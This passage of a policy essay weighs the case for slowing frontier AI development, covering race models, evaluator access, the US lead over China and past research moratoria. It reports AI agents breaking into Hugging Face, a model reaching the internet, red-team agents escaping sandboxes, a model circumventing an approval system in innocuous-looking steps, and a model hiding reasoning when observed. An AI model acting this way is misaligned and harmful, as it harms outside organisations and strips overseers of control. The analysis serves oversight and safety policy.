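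Gan's results also depend on whether safety knowledge lasts, which experiments could test more easily. Researchers could apply fixes developed for one generation of models to the next and count how many still work. Chen and colleagues did a simple version of this when they tried their methods on larger models. The methods still worked well, but those models were far weaker than the best available, and the change from today's models to ones that surpass human experts would be much greater than the change they tested.

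## Whether rivals will keep to a slowdown when nobody agrees on the danger

A company that thinks a slowdown would make everybody safer may still do better by breaking it. It would keep the customers it won by moving faster, while most of the added danger would fall on other people. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but if both race, both end up worse off than if neither had.

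Companies will probably be more tempted to break a slowdown agreement as AI takes over more of their research. Rodriguez (2026) points out that a company that pauses for a month today falls about a month behind. If AI could do all of a rival's research, the same pause might put the company several months behind.

A government can hold rival companies to a slowdown by passing a law that binds all of them. Nobody can pass such a law for both the United States and China, so an agreement between them will last only if each country thinks it is worth keeping.

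### How beliefs about the danger change the best choice

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that are trying to build superintelligence. Each chooses to race or to pause. A country that pauses takes every precaution and can still win, but is less likely to. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which harms both countries equally.

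The table applies their formula to two equally capable countries. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 0 and a catastrophe −4, and a country that races alone has an 82% chance of winning. Only the chance of catastrophe changes from row to row. All the beliefs except the 15% are invented. The payoffs are for one country.

| Believed chance of catastrophe if the winner raced | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race | Its best choice |
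|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.37 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 15% | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.31 | −0.18 | Do what the rival does |
| 40% | 0.50 | −0.82 | −1.13 | −1.30 | Pause, whatever the rival does |

With these payoffs, a country that puts the danger below about 8% will race whatever the other does, and one that puts it above about 26% will pause whatever the other does. A country in between will do what it expects the other to do. Two countries can therefore disagree a good deal and still both pause. If one puts the danger at 15% and the other at 40%, the second will pause regardless, and the first will then prefer to pause too. But if the estimates are 3% and 15%, the first will race and the second will follow.

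Even two countries that both put the danger at 3% would be better off if both paused, since each would get a payoff of 0.50 instead of 0.37, but neither can rely on the other's good intentions. If the only penalty for cheating is that the other country starts racing too, early enough to cancel the cheat's head start, inspectors would need to catch cheating about 60% of the time to deter it. A country that puts the danger at 15% has no wish to cheat on a rival that pauses, and would keep pausing unless it thought the rival was more than about 70% likely to be racing.

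Disagreement about the danger mostly changes the terms of an agreement, but it can also rule one out. The model leaves out the benefits people lose when AI arrives later. To a country that puts the danger at 3%, a joint pause is worth 0.13 or 0.14 of a safe win. If the country expected to lose more than that from the delay, it would refuse even a perfectly enforced agreement. A country that saw no danger would gain nothing from a pause.

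A sceptic may still accept a milder slowdown. According to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*, Amodei argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. Roussel and colleagues also expect that it would sometimes be rational for a country to keep developing AI but take more care, though they have not modelled this middle option.

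### Doubt about winning is different from doubt about the danger

According to the paper, moderate uncertainty about the outcome of the race makes a pause more attractive. When the outcome is fairly predictable, two equal countries will keep a joint pause only if a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. When the outcome is less predictable, 0.8 times is enough. For a country to pause even if its rival raced, a catastrophe would have to be at least 8.9 times as bad as a safe win would be good in the first case, but only 2.2 times in the second.

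This happens because racing helps less when luck matters more. A country that races alone raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82% in the predictable case, but only to 68% in the less predictable one, while the danger from racing is the same in both.

Roussel and colleagues vary how much a small advantage helps. They describe this as uncertainty about whether anybody can build superintelligence, but in their equations somebody always wins. Their result does not show that ignorance of the danger encourages restraint, because the model treats the size of a catastrophe as known. The paper leaves the case where countries disagree about that size to future work.

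Doubt about the danger has no such effect in the table. A country that gives equal weight to a 3% and a 27% chance of catastrophe will act the same as one that is sure of 15%. In practice, without a way to measure the danger, other countries will find it hard to check or change a country's average estimate, so a government that wants to race can always say it believes the chance is 3%.

The trailing country is also harder to persuade to pause. In the predictable version of the model, suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both countries paused. If a catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, the leader will pause while the follower races, because the follower has little to lose.

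The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The paper treats the race as a single decision, but in a real slowdown countries could watch each other and respond every month, which might make cooperation easier.

### Checking conduct and checking safety

Under an agreement with fixed limits, inspectors only need to check what a company did, such as how many chip-hours it used, when it started a training run or how long it waited before using a new model in research. They don't have to judge whether the model is likely to cause a catastrophe. Each party must believe that the others are keeping to the limits, but the parties can have completely different reasons for wanting them.

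Amodei compares a speed limit on self-improving AI to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. An inspector can count missiles without estimating the chance of a nuclear war. If an agreement instead let a country speed up once it had shown that its models were safe, each side would have to trust the other's safety assessments. The people making those assessments would have the same trouble as assessors within a single company.

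Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told The Times of Israel that regulation will be weaker without scientifically valid ways to test models. The lack of such tests is a strong objection to safety gates but a much weaker one to a cap on chip-hours. The AI writer Nathan Lambert argues in Lambert, Sun and Schneider's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. This problem matters most for a waiting period that applies only to significantly better models.

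The parties would also have to agree on what to slow. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's proposal but said that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could hold new capabilities back from the public. That would delay releases without slowing frontier AI itself.

Undeclared chips in a rival country remain a problem. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that the United States speed up work on verification technology so that countries that distrust each other can make agreements. The AI Futures Project has proposed that the United States and China jointly pause frontier research for a couple of years, with checks against cheating that Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* calls "pretty far-out". A slowdown that starts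 soon will probably have to do without such checks on China.

### What embedded evaluators can and cannot check

Advocates hope that evaluators embedded in American companies, with access much like an employee's, will do much of the checking there. Amodei calls these evaluators the key to verifying any commitment on pacing.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October 2026, goes furthest. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto what they publish about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR may say publicly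 whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

With that access, an evaluator should be able to check many promises about conduct. To check a waiting period, the evaluator could read the usage logs and ask the staff about any gaps. Secrecy about architecture would hardly matter, but the ban on customer data could matter more because it might hide a customer that makes training data for the developer.

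METR is also due to work inside OpenAI. An evaluator that both companies trust could tell each, without passing on any secrets, that the other was keeping its promise, which would remove one of the main reasons to cheat.

OpenAI's evaluators have less freedom. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves the teams' members and chooses which staff they may speak to. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Under these terms, an employee's report of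 a broken promise could still stay private for a long time.

OpenAI has also given its evaluators the harder job of assessing its safety rather than its speed. Apollo will examine whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' intentions, and whether anyone would detect it if they did. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. These are worthwhile questions, but none of the work described so far involves checking how fast OpenAI is going.

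Evaluators need more than access to answer the safety questions. After the Hugging Face break-in, three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they left a lot of the analysis to AI agents, and one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. More time would help with that, but evaluators still couldn't turn their findings into a probability of catastrophe.

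Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Those examiners answer to a government, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. A company that chooses its evaluators can choose lenient ones. For now, evaluators can expose a broken promise but can't punish it, and thezvi asks what would give audits and tests any "teeth". A law could help by setting the terms of access and the penalty for a violation.

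### How much delay the United States could afford

Without China's agreement, the American lead limits how long the United States can slow down, and most estimates put that lead at around half a year. ChinaTalk puts Chinese companies six to seven months behind, and the AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months. In October, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, put it at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026).

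ChinaTalk's figure for the American lead relies mainly on Epoch AI, which measures how long Chinese models take to match American ones. The average is about seven months. Epoch uses release dates, so it probably understates the lead, because American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months. ChinaTalk would add about two months for this.

ChinaTalk also estimates that Chinese companies would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. This builds on the Institute for Progress's estimate, based on past trends, that their advantage in compute should put American companies about 13 months ahead. The institute estimates that Chinese companies make up about 6.5 of those months by distilling American models, which leaves a gap of 6.5 months, close to what Epoch observes. But the evidence on distillation is limited, and part of it comes from experiments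 that DeepSeek published with its R1 model.

Besides distillation, Chinese companies can follow by buying specialised training data for much less a few months after American companies paid full price, using methods that others have already shown to work, or stealing secrets. ChinaTalk compares this to drafting in a bicycle race, where a rider saves energy by staying close behind the leader.

A follower that relies on copying the leader slows down when the leader does. Suppose that half of China's progress comes from copying American companies, and that those companies stop improving their models for six months. If the pause immediately ended the benefit of copying, China would make three months of progress, and the American lead would shrink by three months instead of six. In practice, the lead would shrink by between three and six months, because Chinese companies could keep learning from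 the American models that already exist. As they caught up, they would have less to copy, so matching the American companies would be easier than overtaking them.

American companies are trying to make their models harder to copy. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its countermeasures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects attackers to find ways round them. If the countermeasures last, America's lead over China should grow, but an American slowdown would then do less to slow China.

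Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the lead in months is the wrong measure. He estimates that the overall American advantage in compute is about 9 to 1, and that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. Because research is hard to divide among more chips, the American company's research is only about 1.9 times as fast. But it could move roughly 70% of its research compute to safety, security or customers and still match the Chinese company's pace, provided their models were equally good. Parrack adds that a lead is worth little if China can steal the models, and that a slower pace would give American companies time to prevent this.

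Stanford University's AI Index, by contrast, concluded that the performance gap between US and Chinese models had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. This conflicts with the other estimates less than it seems to. On Epoch's index, where the best models score around 160, seven months of progress adds only about ten points, so a small gap in scores can take months to close. The Stanford figure also predates Anthropic's April disclosure of Mythos, a much stronger model.

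Suppose American companies worked at half their usual speed for a year, losing six months of progress, while China carried on as before. In this worst case, a seven-month lead would shrink to one month and a four-month lead would disappear. If China slowed by even a quarter because it had less American progress to follow, the lead would shrink by only three months and would survive on either estimate. A slowdown of about three months therefore looks unlikely to erase the lead, but a year's delay looks risky unless China slows too. All of this could change if one country automated AI research well before the other, since past trends are a poor guide to how quickly a lead would then grow or disappear.

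Better estimates may not settle the argument. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She worries that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against slowing down. A government could reduce that risk by deciding in advance how large a lead is enough.

### The objections of governments and competitors

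The American government has so far refused to slow down. President Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins", TechRadar reports. Hass, who directs the China Center at Brookings, played clips in which one cabinet secretary said that the United States could not lose "the AI arms race" and another said that China was "trailing substantially".

If China is far behind, the United States would still lead after a few months' delay. If the lead is fragile because China can copy or steal American models, racing ahead will not protect it for long. It is also doubtful that a country wins anything by building AI it can't control. These are good replies, but the president doesn't have to accept them, and he can veto a law. Public opinion may matter more. According to 80,000 Hours, four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development.

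China's government has dismissed the calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". The state-run Global Times, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly.

The charge that a slowdown is meant to contain China has some basis. Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible" while they slow down, and Anthropic has argued for tighter chip controls to preserve that lead. Still, a slowdown that applied only to American companies would narrow the lead, which would work against containing China. The charge is much harder to answer when the United States asks China to slow down too. China would have little reason to accept limits that kept it permanently in second place, so an agreement would probably have to offer it something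 in return, such as access to safety research or some relief from chip controls. Amodei opposes relaxing the controls. The two governments have agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents, but it doesn't require either of them to slow down.

In the United States, competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking antitrust law, even if their motive is safety. Amodei concedes that some kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects that a small group of companies with similar commercial interests should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

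He is right about the risk, but companies don't need an exemption to obey a limit that a legislature sets for all of them. They can also act separately. Sam Altman said that OpenAI did not have to wait for an exemption before working on safety, but a company that acts alone faces the prisoner's dilemma again.

Many people also suspect that the leading companies would profit from a slowdown. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but does not think the industry should police itself. Amodei says one advantage of coordinated pacing is that companies would not have to sacrifice their commercial position.

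Whether a slowdown helps the leading company depends on the rule. A ban on training any model stronger than today's best would protect the company that already has it, at least until others caught up. A waiting period would hurt that company most, since it loses the most by not using its model in research. Capping every company at the same number of chip-hours would also mainly restrict the largest ones. The suspicion is therefore a good reason to keep Anthropic and OpenAI from writing the rule, and to look closely at any version they prefer.

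## Slowdowns that began and ended without a measure of the danger

Biologists, the American government and AI companies have all halted research over dangers they could not measure. Most of these halts ended while the danger was still unknown.

| Slowdown | What started it | What stopped | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Scientists' own worries | Two kinds of experiment | About seven months | Graded containment rules |
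| Bird flu, 2012–13 | An outcry over two studies | Work on making the virus spread more easily | A year (60 days planned) | Researchers decided they had waited long enough |
| US virus funding, 2014–17 | Accidents in government laboratories | Federal money for some virus experiments | 38 months | A new review procedure |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | The Hugging Face break-in and tests of Astra | Some training | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | New safeguards |
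| OpenAI, September 2026 | A model that reached the internet | Training and internal use of its best models | 11 days | Repairs after simulated attacks |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Worse behaviour than its predecessor's | The release of one model | Permanent | OpenAI cancelled the release |

### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1975

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. In July 1974 eleven scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or an ability to make toxins that they did not have in nature. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. Laboratories mostly used *E. coli*, which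 also lives in the human gut, so an escaped strain might have spread from person to person.

Nobody had fallen ill, and the signatories admitted they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They wanted the moratorium to last until people had either evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to keep the new molecules from spreading. Since adequate containment would be enough, the moratorium could end even if nobody worked out how dangerous the experiments were.

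The pause on some recombinant DNA experiments ended in February 1975, when about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and sorted experiments into four grades of risk. Higher grades required stronger containment. The group still ruled out a few experiments, such as those using DNA from the most dangerous pathogens. The organisers conceded in their summary that the first estimates of risk would be largely intuitive.

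Assigning the grades only required ranking experiments by risk. Two scientists might have disagreed about whether putting DNA from a tumour virus into bacteria had a one-in-a-thousand or a one-in-a-billion chance of starting an epidemic, and still agreed that the experiment needed a better-sealed laboratory than the same experiment with DNA from a harmless microbe.

The new rules also relied on weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory, and nobody had made such bacteria yet. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama needed more than a year to produce a suitable strain. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, approved the strain in 1976 and made the containment rules a condition of its grants.

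The evidence about the hazard came later, from experiments that the rules allowed. For example, NIH researchers put the DNA of a mouse virus into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria. They reported in 1979 that the viral DNA in the bacteria was far less infectious than the virus itself. By then NIH had begun to relax the rules.

AI companies would find it hard to repeat this. The moratorium covered two kinds of experiment that a biologist could recognise in advance, and the rest of biology carried on. NIH could enforce the rules that followed because it funded the research, whereas AI companies fund their own and expect to earn a great deal from it. AI agents have also found flaws in the software that was supposed to contain them, whereas a weakened bacterium doesn't look for a way out of the laboratory. Researchers have no experiment, comparable to the one with mice, that would show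 whether people could lose control of a much more capable AI.

### The virus research pauses

In 2011 two teams announced they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. After an outcry, flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to stop such work for 60 days. They resumed a year later, saying governments had had time to review the research and several had decided the conditions for allowing it.

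The American government imposed its own pause in October 2014. It stopped new funding for experiments reasonably expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. That summer, government laboratories had exposed dozens of workers to possible anthrax infection, contaminated a flu sample with H5N1 and found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. None of these incidents involved the kind of experiment the pause covered, but they showed that even well-run laboratories make mistakes.

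Unlike the biologists of 1974, the government commissioned a formal risk assessment. Two expert estimates of the danger differed by a factor of at least three million. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby had estimated in 2014 that each year of such work in one laboratory had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the ferret studies, replied that the expected rate was less than one pandemic in 33 billion years.

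The assessment, by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, ran to more than 1,000 pages and did not settle this. It mainly compared modified viruses with natural ones, because there was too little data on human error in laboratories to estimate the absolute risk. An advisory board used it to conclude in May 2016 that only a small share of the experiments needed extra oversight.

The board's advice had taken 19 months, and the pause lasted another 19 months after it. The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a procedure for reviewing the riskiest projects one at a time. Reviewers had to judge whether a project's benefits justified its risks, but no rule set a number for either.

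The assessment helped the government decide which experiments to worry about, even though there was no agreed probability of disaster. This is somewhat encouraging for people who want to slow AI before they can measure the danger. But the government could stop the experiments by withholding money, and scientists who lost three years did not lose a market to a rival company. The question also came back in May 2025, when President Trump ordered a new suspension of federal funding for dangerous research of this kind.

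### The six-month pause that nobody adopted

The Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called on all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the developers did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed it. No leading developer paused. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, announced his own AI company less than four months later.

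The 1974 letter had advantages over the 2023 letter. Its signatories included people who were doing the research and would have to stop, while the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the 2023 letter. Biologists could tell whether an experiment was on Berg's list, but nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4". Neither group of signatories could point to a serious accident.

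The letter was also unclear about how the pause would end. Developers were supposed to use the time to agree on safety protocols, checked by outside experts, that would make their systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The pause was to last at least six months, but the letter did not say what should happen if the protocols were not ready by then.

### OpenAI's August pause

The Hugging Face break-in gave OpenAI a much more definite reason to stop. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a hacking test called ExploitGym, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI learned only after the break-in that its models had had access to what was in effect a shared message board during months of training, according to thezvi. OpenAI later acknowledged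 that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded to the incident by immediately pausing any work on its research computers in which a frontier model could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then examined each kind of work separately and allowed that work to resume once it was safe enough. OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and held back its largest planned run for longer while it trained and tested at a smaller scale. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on customer products continued.

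OpenAI had another reason for caution after deciding on 7 August that Astra, which had played no part in the break-in, might have reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), OpenAI may have been the first leading company to publicly slow work on a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

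As part of its new safeguards, OpenAI isolated risky work so that breaking into one program would not be enough to reach the internet. Detectors now check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are supposed to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

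On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large run because it had met the new requirements, although it continued to hold back some smaller experiments. An engineer could check most of these requirements without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. The company made one broader judgement, that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm from releasing Astra.

In an August letter that thezvi reprints, Senator Bernie Sanders told OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to stop development altogether, as they had once promised to do if they could not control the danger. OpenAI had promised to halt work on a "Critical" model until strong safeguards were in place, so it could argue that a partial halt of a few weeks was enough to keep its promise. Sanders did not say what would allow the companies to start again.

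### The September pause and what has happened since

On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models again, along with their internal use.

This time OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and they succeeded. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. They exploited mistakes in OpenAI's own services and previously unknown flaws in open-source software, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. OpenAI fixed the problems the agents had found, tightened its monitoring and network restrictions,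 and resumed training on 1 October.

OpenAI gave modest grounds for resuming. In the statement that The Tribune quotes, it said its tests had found no easy way for an agent to get online while hiding its actions from the monitors. A model might still find a difficult route, or use an easy one and get caught. OpenAI chose this standard and judged for itself whether it had been met, though the standard may be reasonable, since no network is perfectly secure.

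The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the resumption on 23 October, more than three weeks after training restarted. Outsiders therefore had no chance to object beforehand. The day before the announcement, METR and the safety group Redwood Research had disclosed other weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

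The September escape is evidence against relying on a finished list of safeguards, because OpenAI had completed its list less than a month earlier. The list probably still helped, since OpenAI noticed the escape quickly but had missed the message board for months. But a list covers only the failures its writers thought of, and the agents' tests in September found several more.

Also in September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had behaved worse than its predecessor in tests. OpenAI never had to decide when the model was safe enough, because it gave up on that version. The series continued, and there was a GPT-6.2 Astra by December.

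Anthropic also paused some work. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August, it said it had stopped external tests of hacking ability and suspended its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It had announced a month earlier that its models had broken into three organisations. No such incident prompted its decision in November to delay a pretraining run. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei explains that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time.

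Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who thinks frontier companies should stop capabilities research, argues that each company that stops makes it easier for the others to stop. The events of August are consistent with this but don't show it, because OpenAI and Anthropic each had break-ins of their own to respond to.

### What can start a slowdown

A slowdown is easiest to defend when an incident triggers it. After the break-in, nobody had to estimate how likely OpenAI's agents were to attack another company, because they had just done it. People who disagree about the risk of human extinction can agree that such an attack should not happen and that the company should find out why it did before continuing.

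A rule that triggered a pause after each incident would need somebody to look for incidents. Anthropic found its three break-ins by reviewing 141,000 test runs. KTVU reports that Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May 2026 and that Google disclosed this only in September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal. If each discovery brought a pause, the company that searched hardest would lose the most time. A law would therefore have to require companies to search as well as pause, and penalize hiding an incident more heavily than the incident itself.

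Incidents also work as a trigger only if smaller failures of the same kind come before an irreversible one.

A failed test can stop a model before it does any damage. The company has to set the pass mark in advance, or it can explain away a bad result. The test can compare the model with an earlier one, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, or use a capability threshold such as OpenAI's "Critical" level. Rodriguez points out that some of these thresholds are fairly clear. For example, a model either can or can't find unknown flaws in software that billions of people use, and Astra could.

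Worry alone was enough to cause a slowdown in 1974, because a small profession shared it and the worried researchers could stop their own experiments. It was not enough in 2023. Anthropic's November delay shows that one company may still slow down for a short time because it is worried.

### What can end one

Rodriguez finds safety checkpoints attractive because the slowdown lasts only as long as a company needs to fix the problem, whether that is a week or years. This works only if the tests can show when the problem is gone. She notes that Astra wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it, which makes a good result harder to trust.

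A company can avoid part of this difficulty by recreating the conditions of a past failure and testing whether its safeguards now stop it. Earlier in 2026 OpenAI stopped using a new model internally because the model had learned to work around an approval system through a series of steps that each looked acceptable. The company turned the incidents into tests and began to monitor whole sequences of actions. It did much the same with the hardest ExploitGym tasks after the Hugging Face break-in. If a model passes such a test, the company has probably dealt with the known failure. The result is weaker evidence about failures that have not happened yet, and a model that recognises the test may pass it without having changed.

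A list of safeguards is easier to check than a model's behaviour, and outsiders can do the checking. The main weakness is that the list may be incomplete, as events in September showed. Having a separate team attack the finished defences helps, and it would help more if that team could delay the restart.

A fixed term requires no evidence. A company can plan around the end date, and a rival government knows how long it is being asked to wait. But the date doesn't measure safety, and people often change it. The bird flu pause lasted about six times as long as its organisers had planned. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier recombinant DNA work at Harvard and MIT for three months, then extended the halt. A board of local residents, none of whom worked in the field, heard both sides and recommended early in 1977 that the research go ahead with some extra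 precautions. The extension gave the city time to reach a decision that most people accepted.

### Ending too late or too early

Critics of a slowdown fear that it will never end, because nobody will be able to prove that the danger has passed. Many supporters fear instead that companies will declare the slowdown over as soon as it starts to hurt them.

Some pauses drag on and others end quickly, which seems to depend on who decides when to resume and what they lose by waiting. The virus funding pause lasted another 19 months after the advisory board had reported, and the officials who could end it were not the people losing their research. OpenAI's pauses ended within weeks, and the company both decided when to resume and bore the losses from waiting. Rodriguez writes that every week a company waits, its rivals may win over customers, investors and researchers with a better model. Amodei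 calls even six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes Anthropic's choice of a much shorter waiting period than Amodei recommends to pressure from investors.

None of this proves that OpenAI resumed for commercial reasons. Eleven days may have been long enough to repair the flaws, and cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that the company cared about more than speed. OpenAI's head of alignment, Mia Glaese, said in August that "we are very far from everything running back to normal", Forkast reports. But while pausing work on Astra, OpenAI had also said it would eventually release the model. Outsiders could not tell whether the restart was careful or hasty, because they had not seen the conditions in advance and nobody independent confirmed that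 OpenAI had met them.

A company's voluntary pause is therefore at greater risk of ending too early, while a legal halt that lasts until developers prove their models safe is at greater risk of never ending. The 2023 letter's standard of proof would have had this effect if governments had adopted it.

Legislators can limit both risks by deciding in advance what happens if people still disagree. Suppose a law slows development for up to six months and then lapses unless the legislature votes to renew it, so that an official can't prolong the slowdown by doing nothing. A company may return to full speed earlier if outside inspectors confirm that it has completed a published list of safeguards, but its own assurance isn't enough. The law might still lapse while the danger was high, or a frightened legislature might keep renewing it, but legislators would have to make that decision in public.

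### Slowing down for years instead of pausing

Some people would slow AI progress continuously, so that nobody has to decide when a slowdown should start or end. One ambitious version would begin as soon as governments could manage it and would spread as much progress as AI made in 2025 over five to ten years. Slower progress would also give workers and lawmakers longer to adapt, which is a reason to want it even for people who aren't worried about extinction.

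The main advantage of a steady slowdown over a pause is that nobody has to guess which period will be the most dangerous. Suppose the next five years of progress at full speed include one critical year, when extra time for safety research would be especially valuable, but nobody knows which year it is. At 80% of full speed, each year's worth of progress takes 15 months, so the critical stage is certain to last three months longer. A three-month pause adds the same time only if it falls within that stage.

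But the mild slowdown also causes a longer delay. Five years of progress would take six and a quarter, and only a fifth of the extra 15 months would fall in the critical stage. A three-month pause at a random time has a one-in-five chance of falling in that stage, so on average a fifth of its delay falls there too. If nobody has any idea when the critical stage will come, the two policies gain the same useful time on average for each month of delay, though the mild slowdown doesn't depend on luck. If incidents or test results provide even a rough warning, a government can do better by saving most of the delay for later.

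A permanent slowdown still requires a judgement about danger, because somebody has to choose between 80% of full speed and 20%, and that choice depends on how dangerous the faster pace would be. People would need to know that it is safe to keep going slowly, just as they would need to know that it is safe to end a pause. A pause is also simpler to enforce, because an inspector can more easily see whether a training run has stopped than whether progress has fallen by a fifth.

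The larger obstacle is that a long slowdown uses up a country's lead. At 80% of full speed, American companies would lose 2.4 months of progress a year. If China did not slow down, a seven-month lead would last about three years. At a fifth of full speed, the mildest pace in the ambitious version, it would last less than nine months. The United States could try the milder policy alone for a year or two, but it could not follow the ambitious one for long without China's agreement.
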